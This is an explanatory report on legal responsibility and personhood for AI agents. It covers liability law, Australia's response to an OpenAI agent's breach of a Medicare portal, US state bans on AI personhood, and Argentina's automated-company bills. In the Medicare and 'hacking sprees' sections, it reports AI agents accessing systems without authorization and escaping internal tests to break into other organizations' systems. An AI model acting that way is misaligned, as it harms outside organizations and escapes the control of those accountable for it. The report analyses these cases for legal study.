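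A liability cap binds only the parties to the contract. Hugging Face had not agreed to any terms for OpenAI's experiment, so no contract between OpenAI and its customers could limit Hugging Face's claim. Contracts among the companies determine who ultimately bears the cost, but they don't stop an outsider from suing any of the companies. They are also of little use if the deployer cannot pay a judgment or is a company run by an AI system.

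Strangers harmed by an online agent may also be unable to sue for negligence. These agents mostly cause financial loss, and in many US states a negligence claim doesn't cover financial loss without injury or property damage. Negligent misrepresentation, the claim in Moffatt's case, is one exception. Only individuals can claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, so a company whose systems an agent disrupts can't use it.

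Responsibility is even harder to assign when a user authorizes an agent to do something that a third party forbids. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 because Perplexity's browser agent shopped on Amazon for customers who had let it use their accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop temporarily, finding strong evidence that the agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court then suspended the order. If the judge's reasoning is upheld, a user's consent will not protect an agent's developer from legal claims by the website's owner.

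Courts have also begun to treat some AI services as products, which could make the developer liable. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against Character.AI over a chatbot app that her son had used before his suicide. The parties later agreed to settle.

Organizations may be deployers of AI agents without knowing it. *Law at the Speed of AI* observes that staff in most organizations already use agents without approval, and argues that directors ought to know about harm from this use. It treats strict liability for deployers as an open question, but warns that if a legislature imposed it before companies could manage or insure the risk, the liability would discourage them from using agents.

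### Tracing conduct back to human choices

*Operational Agency* proposes a method for courts that have to sort out these contributions. It would treat an AI system's observable behavior as evidence about the people behind it. A court would look at three features:

- how the system pursues goals, as a proxy for intent
- how it predicts the results of its actions, as a proxy for foresight
- what safeguards its makers built in, as a proxy for the standard of care

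The court would then draw a causal graph, with a point for each person, company and AI system involved and links showing how they influenced one another. It would use the graph to divide responsibility among developers, deployers, users and "fine-tuners," who adapt an existing model by training it further.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Copyright law has several grounds for holding a person liable, but all of them are hard to apply here. Direct infringement requires a deliberate act of copying, and the user only asked for a report. Contributory infringement requires knowledge or willful blindness. Vicarious liability requires the right and ability to supervise, which the user arguably lacked once the agents were running. The developer can reply that its product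 has many lawful uses.

A court could use the graph to investigate why the agent treated mass copying as an acceptable way to complete the task. The evidence would point to the developer if it had trained the agent to finish tasks by any means and built no check on copying, or to the deployer if it had switched off such a check. The same analysis can clear a defendant, such as a user who gave an ordinary instruction to a system with sound safeguards.

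The proposal is most convincing on safeguards, because somebody chose them and records of the choice probably exist. It is less convincing when it links an AI system's goals to human intent. A model can acquire a tendency in training that nobody wanted, so its single-minded pursuit of a goal may be evidence that its makers were careless, which is enough for negligence but not for a crime that requires intent. The method also needs logs and training records, which the defendants hold, and it can't begin when nobody can trace an agent's owner.

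### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that versions of their models had escaped from internal tests and broken into other organizations' systems. *The OpenAI and Anthropic AI Hacking Sprees* (Newman, 2026) describes the question of legal responsibility as unsettled.

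*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament. It reports that the agent in the Medicare case was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and that someone had asked it to research medical spending. OpenAI was therefore both developer and deployer, and no outside customer appears to have been involved, which should have made it easier to identify who was responsible. The agent obtained public and non-public data, but OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information.

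Nobody has faced a legal penalty. The Australian government set up a task force whose inquiry was to examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). By November, OpenAI was not going to face criminal penalties, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). OpenAI apologized in public and to a parliamentary inquiry. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

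The most likely offense, unauthorized access to restricted data, would have been difficult to charge. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie gives it as a relevant example but declines to judge whether anyone committed an offense. A prosecutor must prove that the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorized. The law doesn't recognize intent or knowledge in an AI agent, so the prosecutor would have to prove that a person or the company had both. OpenAI had recorded the June incident by August 12, but learning about a breach afterward doesn't show that the company intended it.

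Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a prosecutor can prove a company's intention or knowledge without identifying a guilty individual, by showing that its corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wanted a prosecution and asked how OpenAI could give agents internet access with so little oversight. But poor oversight seems more like negligence than a culture that tolerated breaking into government systems, and negligence is not enough for this offense.

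The operational agency method would probably make OpenAI liable in a civil case, since the company chose to run the agent without its usual safeguards. However, Australia had little to claim because Albanese described the direct effects as minor. The breach may still count against OpenAI in California, where the attorney general's complaint refers to attacks on "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information."

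### What Australia proposed

On November 10, 2026, the Australian government published 18 recommendations from its review and accepted all of them. It also announced an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could "enforce significant penalties" against companies that breach mandatory safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. Reuters' headline was *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), but the recommendation is only that the government consider mandatory reporting. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

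A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would address only part of the delay. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare on September 10, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after the company learned of it. The first 54 days passed before OpenAI had recorded the incident, and shortening them would require a duty to monitor agents while they run. The government was also slow, taking nine days to get the news to the prime minister's office.

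The most significant idea for assigning responsibility is a possible "failure to prevent" offense, which a developer would commit if a model it built engaged in "harmful conduct" and the company had not taken reasonable precautions. Prosecutors would no longer need to prove that anyone at the company intended or knew about the act. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded."

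Australia already has a similar offense for companies that fail to prevent their associates from bribing foreign officials. A company can avoid conviction by proving that it had adequate procedures against bribery. The AI recommendation leaves open whether the company or the prosecutor would have to prove what steps the company took. Who has to prove this may decide many cases, because the company holds the records.

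The wording also covers only developers, so a bank that gave a purchased model far too much access to its customers' accounts would fall outside it. "Harmful conduct" has no definition yet. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws, and a court might hesitate to call an intrusion harmful when the government had called its effects minor.

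Walsh argues that AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough," and wants the people in charge of them to be criminally liable. The review's eighth recommendation, which contains the new offense, also suggests criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance," but does not specify whether these would apply to executives.

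## Should an AI system itself be a legal person?

The rules on driverless cars and AI agents, including the offense that Australia is considering, all make a human or a company pay the damages or take the punishment. A more radical proposal would hold the AI system itself responsible. If the software behind the robotaxi were a legal person, the cyclist could sue it, and it would owe her the damages. In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) writes that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and, for now, none should.

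### Usefulness and moral worth

The law treats companies as persons because this is useful, and humans as persons because of what they are. Chesterman calls these the instrumental and inherent reasons. Legal personhood is useful for a warehouse firm, for example, because the firm can sign a lease and defend a lawsuit in its own name. It would be impractical for all its shareholders to do so together.

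Lawmakers have more freedom over the rights of companies than over those of human beings. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that the law creates companies and other "fictional" persons, so it can choose their rights to suit public policy and can dissolve them. The law recognizes human beings as persons but does not create them, and a state may not withdraw their basic rights.

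Arguments about responsibility mostly appeal to usefulness. People who make them need to show only that making an AI system a legal person would help someone get paid or stop a harm, not that the system is conscious or deserves anything.

### Europe's "electronic persons"

On February 16, 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose civil law rules for robots. Members worried that once a robot made its own decisions, the ordinary rules might not identify anyone who had to pay for the damage. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) lists six options for the Commission to explore. Five of them concern money:

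- compulsory insurance for some kinds of robot
- a fund to compensate people when no insurance covers the damage
- limited liability for makers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or jointly buy insurance
- a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot
- a public register linking each robot to its fund

The remaining option, in paragraph 59(f), was to create a specific legal status for robots "in the long run". At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could then have "the status of electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The Parliament also raised the possibility of applying electronic personality to cases where robots make autonomous decisions or otherwise deal independently with third parties.

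This was a request for study and changed no law. In the same resolution, the Parliament declared that, "at least at the present stage", responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. The five financial options would also have achieved most of the purpose of legal personhood. With a register and a fund, an injured person would know where to claim and there would be money to pay the claim, whether or not the robot was a legal person.

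Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter against legal personality for robots. She appealed for more signatures in *AI and Robotics* because she feared that the Commission's forthcoming AI strategy might include it (Nevejans, 2018). Euronews (2018) reported that more than 150 experts had signed by mid-April 2018 and quoted their view that the status would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". The RENFORCE Blog (2018) counted 257 signatories by June 8.

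The signatories compared the proposal with existing kinds of legal status. If a robot had the legal status of a human, it might hold human rights, which they thought would contradict the European Convention on Human Rights. If it had the status of a company, humans would have to represent and direct it, as UP' Magazine reports. A trust, in which one person manages property for another's benefit, would still need a human trustee.

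A legislature can invent a new status, so this comparison does not show that electronic persons are impossible. The point about companies is stronger. Someone would have to open the robot's bank account, hire its lawyer and decide whether to settle, and the injured person could probably have sued that same firm anyway. Critics also warned that the law would let manufacturers escape liability, according to Gizmodo.

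The EU then backed away. The Commission's AI strategy of April 2018 did not propose electronic persons. In November 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission concluded that liability law did not need to give autonomous systems legal personality, because existing persons or bodies could answer for the harm. In October 2020 the Parliament itself recommended liability rules based on the view that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU has since chosen to treat software as a product whose makers are liable for its defects.

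### An agent with no owner

AI agents have given supporters of personhood a better example than the robot. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that earns enough to pay its own server bills, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. A court looking for the responsible person would find nobody. The same could happen with an agent built from open-source code by contributors around the world, because it may be practically impossible to trace liability to any one of them.

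Suppose a man sets up an agent to buy and resell concert tickets, then dies without heirs. Two years later the agent, which has $30,000 in a digital wallet, sells 500 tickets that do not exist. The buyers have a good claim but no one to sue. If the law made the agent a person with a registered address and a duty to repay people it defrauds, they could sue the agent and collect the $30,000.

Leibo and colleagues find a precedent in maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so the law lets a claimant bring an action *in rem*, meaning against a thing. Officials arrest the ship, and if the owners do not defend it in court and satisfy the claim, the court can order the ship or its cargo sold to pay the judgment. A court might similarly seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its core software.

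They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart, much as property law can let someone use land without letting them sell it. An agent could make contracts and be subject to sanctions without having a vote, and without anyone having to settle whether it was conscious. Each agent would need an "address", a lasting way to identify it, contact it and impose consequences on it. Companies get one by registering. An agent could register too, or use a cryptographic identity, a digital credential that others can check and cannot easily forge.

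Alexander and colleagues reject the ship comparison, at least as an argument for personhood. The US Supreme Court decided *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* in 1828 without anyone supposing that the casks had legal duties. An action *in rem* gives a court authority over property when the owner is absent or unknown, and the ruling binds everyone with an interest in that property. Lawmakers could therefore let the ticket buyers make claims against the wallet without making the agent a legal person.

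That seems legally right, but it gives Leibo and colleagues much of what they want, since the buyers get paid either way. Personhood would add something only if lawmakers also wanted the agent to owe continuing duties, such as keeping insurance.

Either version is harder to apply to software than to ships. A ship is a large and valuable object that has to enter a port. The agent's code may have no resale value, its wallet may open only with a password no human knows, and a copy may keep running on a server in another country. A shipowner also has a reason to come to court, to get the ship back, but no one would come to court for the ticket agent.

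### A shield for its makers

Personhood could make things worse for people harmed by systems that do have an owner. Chesterman warns that if a driverless car were its own legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, "an empty formality if that 'person' owns nothing". He cites a 2017 article on this point, *Of, for, and by the People*, by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. A cyclist who lost $80,000 would collect only $10,000 if that was all the manufacturer had put in the car's account.

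Kalantry (2025) gives the same warning in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. Making a nonhuman entity a legal person usually protects the people who fund or control it from being sued. This is tolerable for companies because they earn money and own property, which AI systems generally do not. The ticket agent is an exception, but a robotaxi's fares belong to the robotaxi company.

Supporters of personhood reply that the law could require an AI system to have insurance, a bond or assets of its own. Courts could also "pierce the veil", as they sometimes do with companies, and make the developers pay if they had used the AI system to commit fraud. Kalantry answers that nobody could be sure the developers had set aside enough, because the scale of harm that AI can do is unknown. Kalantry adds that the developers would always have more money than they had allocated to the AI system, and that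 courts rarely pierce the veil.

Her answer on insurance is less convincing than her answer on the veil. States already set insurance minimums for driverless cars, although nobody knows what the worst crash will cost. But insurance also removes much of the reason for personhood. Britain's 2018 Act makes the insurer pay a person injured by a self-driving car without making the car a legal person.

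A different reply is that the shield comes from limited liability, not personhood. In most US states a general partnership is a legal entity separate from its partners, yet the partners are personally liable for its debts. Katherine Forrest, a lawyer quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, notes that one legal person can own another. Whether the owner is then liable depends on several things, including whether the two followed the formalities of separate entities. A legislature could make the robotaxi's software a person and still hold the company liable for everything the software did.

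Under such a law the cyclist would lose nothing but gain little, because she would still sue the company. Her main gain would be a claim against the company as if it were the software's employer. O'Keefe and his co-authors' proposal to place duties on software, without necessarily giving it rights, could also give her that claim. So the main case in which personhood might decide whether a victim gets paid is an agent with no owner.

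Some writers count protecting developers as a benefit of personhood, because full liability might slow innovation. Kalantry replies that AI companies are already innovating quickly with enormous funding, and that protected developers would probably take more risks and release products they had not properly checked. Chesterman points out that commerce does not require AI personhood, because software can already make contracts for the people who use it.

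### Punishing software and telling copies apart

An AI system that owed damages might also face penalties, and it is unclear what these could be. Chesterman objects that synthetic persons lack "assets, conscience, or mortality". A fine would take money from whoever funded the system, and a prison sentence would be meaningless. He mentions writers who would put robots on trial and punish them by reprogramming or destroying them, but regulators can already order much the same without a trial. Some writers argue that AI systems would respond to penalties, which would be a reason to impose them even if nobody thought a machine deserved to suffer.

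If AI systems were legal persons, courts would also have to decide which system to hold liable. A court would have to decide whether the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack were one defendant, because they ran on the same developer's models, or 700. If the ticket agent had copied itself a hundred times before the judgment, the court would have to decide whether each copy owed the buyers their money. If someone merged two agents, the new agent might or might not inherit the debts of both.

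Neither side has fully settled which entity would be the legal person. Leibo and colleagues narrow the problem by considering only persistent agents that remember past interactions, not the models underneath them. Alexander and colleagues would consider only "suitably individuated" systems, and they list the choice between systems and instances of systems among the questions the literature has left open.

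Lawmakers could choose a rule for what counts as a single AI system. Minnesota's failed bill would have counted the software in many cars as one driver. When companies merge, the surviving company normally takes on the debts of both, and a register of AI agents could apply the same principle to copies and mergers. But the register would list only agents whose operators had filed the paperwork, and claimants can already sue those operators. It would miss agents run by swindlers, who would not register them, and copies of agents whose owners had died.

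### Object, fictional person or legal identity

Alexander and colleagues compare three ways the law could classify AI systems. They judge each by how well it would let the parts of the law fit together, rather than starting from a view about whether AI systems have moral worth.

| Status | Who would owe damages | Could the state withdraw it? | Main difficulty for responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
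| Object, as now | Makers, deployers, owners or users | There is no status to withdraw | No one to sue if no owner can be found |
| Fictional person, like a company | The AI system's own fund, and anyone else the law keeps liable | Yes | The fund may be empty, and the makers may be out of reach |
| Legal identity, like a human | The AI system itself | Almost never | Its rights would limit what regulators could do to it |

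They would continue to treat today's AI systems as legal objects. This already causes some strain in the law on damages, because an AI system can act in ways that neither its developer nor its user intended, whereas a dog's owner knows that dogs can bite and how to prevent it. But courts have tools for complicated cases, such as strict liability and shared liability, and legislatures can add insurance and licensing requirements. They think treating current AI systems as persons would cause more confusion than it removed.

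They expect the balance to change if robots become much more like humans. People might want to marry a companion robot, leave it an inheritance or set it free, and the law does not allow any of this with an object. They argue that company-style personhood would not suit such a robot, because a fictional person is an arrangement among humans who act on its behalf, and the state can cancel it. They tentatively favor legal identity, the status that human beings have, for a small class of hypothetical systems. For humans, it brings rights to life and due process, and freedom from slavery.

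Those rights would make the AI system harder to control after it had done harm. California's motor vehicle department could bar Waymo's cars from freeways in a day, and a company can update its whole fleet overnight. If the software had rights to life and due process, deleting it would presumably require something like a trial, and it might be able to contest an update that changed its character.

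Leibo and colleagues would build a different bundle of rights and duties for each purpose, while Alexander and colleagues predict that such hybrids will fail. Alexander and colleagues point to slavery, under which the law treated people as persons in some respects and as property in others. That example is a serious warning about any system that has moral worth, but a much weaker objection to a modest bundle for a ticket-selling agent. An agent that can be sued but cannot marry is not much stranger than a company, which can go to court but cannot vote.

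Chesterman suggests a status short of personhood for limited uses such as automated trading. An AI system could act for humans but never in its own name, so its acts would always trace back to someone. Contract law already works roughly this way. He sums up his position as "guardianship today, openness tomorrow", and would reconsider if a system demonstrated sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability.

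### US states that exclude AI from personhood

Four US states have passed laws on whether an AI system can be a legal person. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) shows that the first three differ, because Idaho and Utah prohibit personhood for AI while North Dakota only defines a word. Tennessee's law, which appears to be the most recent, is like North Dakota's. It became Public Chapter 781 on April 28, 2026, according to FastDemocracy.

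| State | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Bars the grant of personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Leaves AI out of the general definition of "person" in the state's laws |
| Utah | 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood for AI, animals, the environment and other things |
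| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the word "person" in the state's laws |

Both definitional laws were broader when first proposed. Liebman reports that North Dakota's original bill would have denied personhood even to corporations. Tennessee's would have defined "life" and "natural person" as well as "person", but the Senate removed the first two definitions in April, according to LegiList's *SB 837*.

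Most sponsors were not mainly concerned with responsibility for harm. Utah's sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, told legislators that "a person is a person, and a tree is not." In Idaho, Representative Tammy Nichols warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. She wanted to stop campaigners from using legal personhood to protect animals and nature, according to East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*. She later told Kalantry that personhood for AI would undermine natural rights and cause confusion by treating machines like humans or corporations in courts and contracts.

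The sponsors of Tennessee's AI bill were concerned mostly with human dignity. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites attempts to run chatbots for public office and the suicides of people who had become attached to chatbots. Senator Mark Pody wanted a line between man-made systems and "God-created life."

The argument about liability is clearest in Oklahoma. Representative Cody Maynard told SAN that his bill would ensure that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI." The state House passed it 94 to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no action after April 21, and the bill does not appear to have become law. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that Maynard might bring back some of his AI proposals.

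Bills elsewhere go further than the four laws. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*, the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from being spouses. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare that no AI system is conscious and bar AI systems from being spouses, managers or owners of property. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, the Ohio bill's sponsor answered that humans bear God's image. The bill was still pending in June and will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the two-year session closes at the end of December.

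### Are the bans premature?

In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost, who runs an organization called The Harder Problem, argues that laws on AI consciousness should be open to revision as the science changes. He accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. None of the laws or bills he examined expires or provides for a scientific review. He would add a sunset clause, so that a law lapsed after, say, ten years unless legislators renewed it. Failing that, he suggests a mandatory review that could be triggered if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had materially changed.

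A later legislature can repeal these laws, so Rost exaggerates when he writes that they close the question permanently. They do restrict courts and agencies until they are repealed, and a sunset clause would do little harm. His objection fits the bills in Ohio and Missouri best, because those would put a factual claim about consciousness into law. Tennessee's law only defines a word for the state's statutes. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June.

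Kalantry agrees that AI should not be a legal person today but finds the legislators' reasons inconsistent. Nichols and Brooks tied personhood to being human, yet both of their laws preserve corporate personhood. Kalantry would instead ask what interests an entity has and whether making it a person would benefit society, and the answers could change as AI develops.

The bans change very little for the cyclist. Kalantry knows of no court that has made an AI system a person, so no company has yet been able to use one to avoid liability. The bans keep companies from doing so, but they do not decide which company should pay. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, told SAN that it would help more to settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, because the liability rules for each are so different.

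The bans probably do not stop a state from treating driving software as the operator of a car, since software treated as the operator under a law like Texas's owns nothing and cannot be sued. But where a traffic code defines a driver as a "person" who drives, a definition like Tennessee's could put software outside the code unless another provision brought it in. The ticket buyers might still have a remedy under the bans, because a court would not have to treat the agent as a person to seize a wallet.

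Companies remain legal persons under all four laws. Idaho's section, reproduced in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), protects the status of any corporation or other business entity that the state recognized before July 1, 2022. Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey, who argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the personhood of corporations that AI operates.

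## Can a company run by an AI system take on the responsibility?

Software can run a company, and Halsey's objection to Idaho's ban on AI personhood rests on that possibility. The company, not the software, would sign the contracts, own the money and owe the damages. For anyone the software harms, the important questions are how much money the company has and which humans the law can still hold liable.

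### An LLC with nobody in it

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in two articles (2014 and 2015) that US law already allows a company with no humans in it. He relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a business form that protects its owners from the company's debts and lets them write most of their own rules. An ordinary corporation would not work as well, because Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, requires every director to be a human being. Bayern's method has four steps:

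1. A person forms an LLC by filing a short document with a state, and becomes its only owner, or "member".
2. The member adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company. It provides that the company will do whatever a certain algorithm decides.
3. The agreement binds the company as well as the member, as the uniform LLC act on which many states base their law expressly provides.
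4. The member withdraws without naming a successor. The agreement still binds the company, so the algorithm's decisions still count as the company's decisions.

One obstacle is that the uniform act dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can let the company continue anyway, because this rule is not on the act's list of rules that an agreement may not change. If a court disagreed, two LLCs could own each other, so that each always had a member and no human owned either.

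Bayern argues that the software gets much of the practical benefit of being a legal person, since it can hold property and make contracts through a company that nobody else controls. He does not claim that it becomes a legal person.

### What other scholars replied

The lawyer Matthew Scherer rejected this reading of the statutes in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). The 90-day rule makes most sense as a grace period, for instance to let the heirs of a sole owner decide whether to carry on the business. A judge who saw it that way would hesitate to let a contract extend the 90 days indefinitely. State laws also differ. Under Delaware's LLC statute, a company without members dissolves unless someone joins within 90 days or another period set in its agreement.

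Lynn LoPucki, a specialist in business law, thought Bayern was right and found this alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that software could control several kinds of companies, that criminals would be among the first to benefit, and that states would be slow to stop it because they compete for registration fees. Wyoming took a step toward the arrangement Bayern described in 2021 by allowing certain blockchain-based LLCs to choose management by algorithm.

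No court appears to have ruled on an LLC that has no members and is run by software. A judge would probably face the question only after such a company had harmed someone or stopped paying its debts. By then the person who set it up might be hard to find.

### Without a company, the members may pay

People who run a business through software without registering a company lack the protection that Bayern's LLC would provide. The leading example is *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, which a federal court in California considered in March 2023. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group whose rules run partly as code on a blockchain and whose members usually vote with digital tokens. The bZx DAO controlled a platform for lending and trading cryptocurrency. In November 2021 a hacker tricked one of its developers into giving up access keys and stole about $55 million. Users who lost money sued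 for negligence.

The founders had moved control of the platform from an LLC to the DAO. According to a US financial regulator, they believed this would put the platform beyond the reach of enforcement. The DAO had no registered form, so the court applied the default rule that two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are general partners, whether or not they meant to form a partnership. Holders of the DAO's tokens could vote on how to run the platform and spend its money. The court held that the users had plausibly alleged a partnership, and let the negligence claim proceed against the two founders and two investment firms that held tokens.

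This ruling decided only whether the lawsuit could continue, so it did not establish that anyone was a partner or had been careless. Each partner is personally liable for all of the partnership's debts, though a claimant must normally exhaust the partnership's own assets before collecting from a partner. In November 2024 another federal judge in California let a lawsuit based on a similar theory proceed against large investors in a different organization, Lido DAO.

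The same default rules would apply to an AI agent. If two friends set one up to trade for profit and never register a company, they are probably partners. If one person does so alone, that person owns the business and owes its debts. The rules fail only when no living human owns or runs the business, as with the ticket-selling agent whose owner had died.

### What Argentina's bill would allow

President Javier Milei's government in Argentina wants to create a registered form for businesses run by AI systems. *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval, reports that the government sent Congress a bill on May 29, 2026. The bill would overhaul the country's 1972 companies law. According to Convergencia Latina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote*, deregulation minister Federico Sturzenegger told a Senate committee in June that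 it would create two kinds of business: the automated company, managed by software or robots, and the decentralized autonomous organization (DAO).

Article 14 of the government's draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades*, defines an automated company as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. It may take any of the legal forms in the draft. Its articles of association must declare that it is automated, and its name must include the word "Automatizada". The company "answers with its assets" for damage that its algorithms or agents cause to others.

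Many of the companies the press calls "non-human" are ordinary companies without staff. Under Article 1, a company exists when one or more persons commit to contribute to it and share in its profits and losses. Under Article 11, the common kinds of company must publish the names of their members and managers. If a woman let an AI agent handle all the ordering and repairs for her chain of vending machines, she could register an automated company, but she would still own it and collect the profits.

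She would not owe its debts, however. Article 18 limits members' liability to the contributions they have promised. Article 3 allows a court to disregard the company, and make its members or controllers pay, when someone has used it to break the law or frustrate the rights of others. The claimant does not have to prove intent to defraud, so disregarding the company is easier than piercing the veil in American law. But under the draft, courts are to apply the exception restrictively.

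Article 14 may also help victims because it does not mention fault. A court could read it as imposing strict liability, and a victim would then not have to identify a careless engineer.

The DAO is closer to the advertised idea. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes a bill in which human shareholders are optional, but draws on legal analyses to show that several humans remain:

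- a legal representative, who binds the organization when an act needs a person's signature
- a promoter, who is liable without limit for the obligations of its formation
- a compliance officer, wherever the rules against money laundering apply.

The promoter's liability covers only the obligations that arise when the organization is set up, so someone defrauded three years later would probably get nothing from the promoter. Signing documents does not by itself make the representative liable for what the software does. According to one of the legal analyses, a director who configures or supervises an AI system remains answerable for its conduct, but this protects victims only if the organization has such a director.

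### The government's retreat

Sturzenegger told senators on June 24 that there was no reason to think companies run by AI systems would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Some specialists disagreed, including the corporate lawyer Ricardo Nissen, who calls the bill "the consecration of trickery" (ANDigital, 2026, *Drástica advertencia por la nueva Ley General de Sociedades*).

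On August 19 Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's bloc in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need a person responsible for them. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that the original bill let companies use AI for management decisions without specifying that anyone had to be responsible. Bullrich said the aim was to ensure that someone could be held responsible.

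Her wording leaves a gap. She spoke of "physical" people being responsible, but also said that the management body should include at least a legal person competent to control automated systems. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) likewise describes the new rule as requiring a human or a legal person. A legal person can be another company, so unless the final text excludes it, an automated company might satisfy the rule by appointing a second automated company with $100 in the bank. The draft also bars public registries from adding their own conditions, so they could not fix this afterward.

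The bill appears not to have reached a vote of the full Senate. In August its supporters did not expect one before the second week of September. The government then called an extraordinary session of Congress for December, limited to eleven subjects. The companies bill is not among the subjects listed in La Arena's *El Gobierno oficializó el llamado a Sesiones Extraordinarias* (2026). Unless the government widens the agenda, the bill has to wait until the ordinary session opens in March 2027.

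### A rival bill with a human on duty

*Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, a competing proposal in the Cámara de Diputados, Argentina's lower house, starts from the principle that every company must have at least one identifiable, responsible human who lives in the country. It would also recognize automated companies and DAOs and give both limited liability, but unlike the government's bill, it would attach conditions to that protection.

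An automated company would have to appoint a human compliance officer, who would be responsible for ensuring that its software operates lawfully and that it meets its obligations to tax authorities, workers and consumers. If the post stayed vacant for more than 30 days, limited liability would be suspended. Managers and members who had consented to or tolerated the vacancy would then be personally liable for debts that arose during the vacancy. Appointing a new officer would restore the protection, but only for later debts.

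This is a clever sanction because it falls on the people who can fill the post and gives them a reason to notice when an officer resigns. But the bill does not specify whether the officer must pay damages personally, and a company could hire someone with little money and little influence over the software. That person could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The danger is somewhat smaller if the company registers its important algorithms and keeps the entries up to date, because the officer is then presumed to have been diligent.

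Larger or riskier automated companies would need liability insurance, and later regulations would set the thresholds. All automated companies would have to keep enough records for a court to reconstruct their software's important decisions. For DAOs, the bill would turn something like the *Sarcuni* ruling into a statute. If a DAO operated anonymously, with no contact person or identifiable owners, anyone who had governed it in practice or benefited from it would be liable without limit. This is broader than partnership liability, since a person can benefit from a business without being a co-owner.

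### Milei against Harari

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected to the government's plan in June, arguing that removing a clearly accountable human from a company's decisions creates the sort of liability gap that company law exists to prevent. An AI system cannot go to prison, so the threat that restrains human executives does not work on it. Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari pointed out that this company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and went on to rule the region as a private empire.

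Milei replied on June 18 in Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He wrote that legal personhood lets an organization have a net worth and brings its legal relationships together. If AI-run firms are riskier than others, he argued, it matters more to identify the assets that a claimant can seize through a court. He considered a net worth to claim against better "than no protection at all". An AI-run firm would face the same penalties as a company whose human managers do wrong, and a court could dissolve it. He added that the Dutch East India Company did its damage with powers that a state had given it, including military force.

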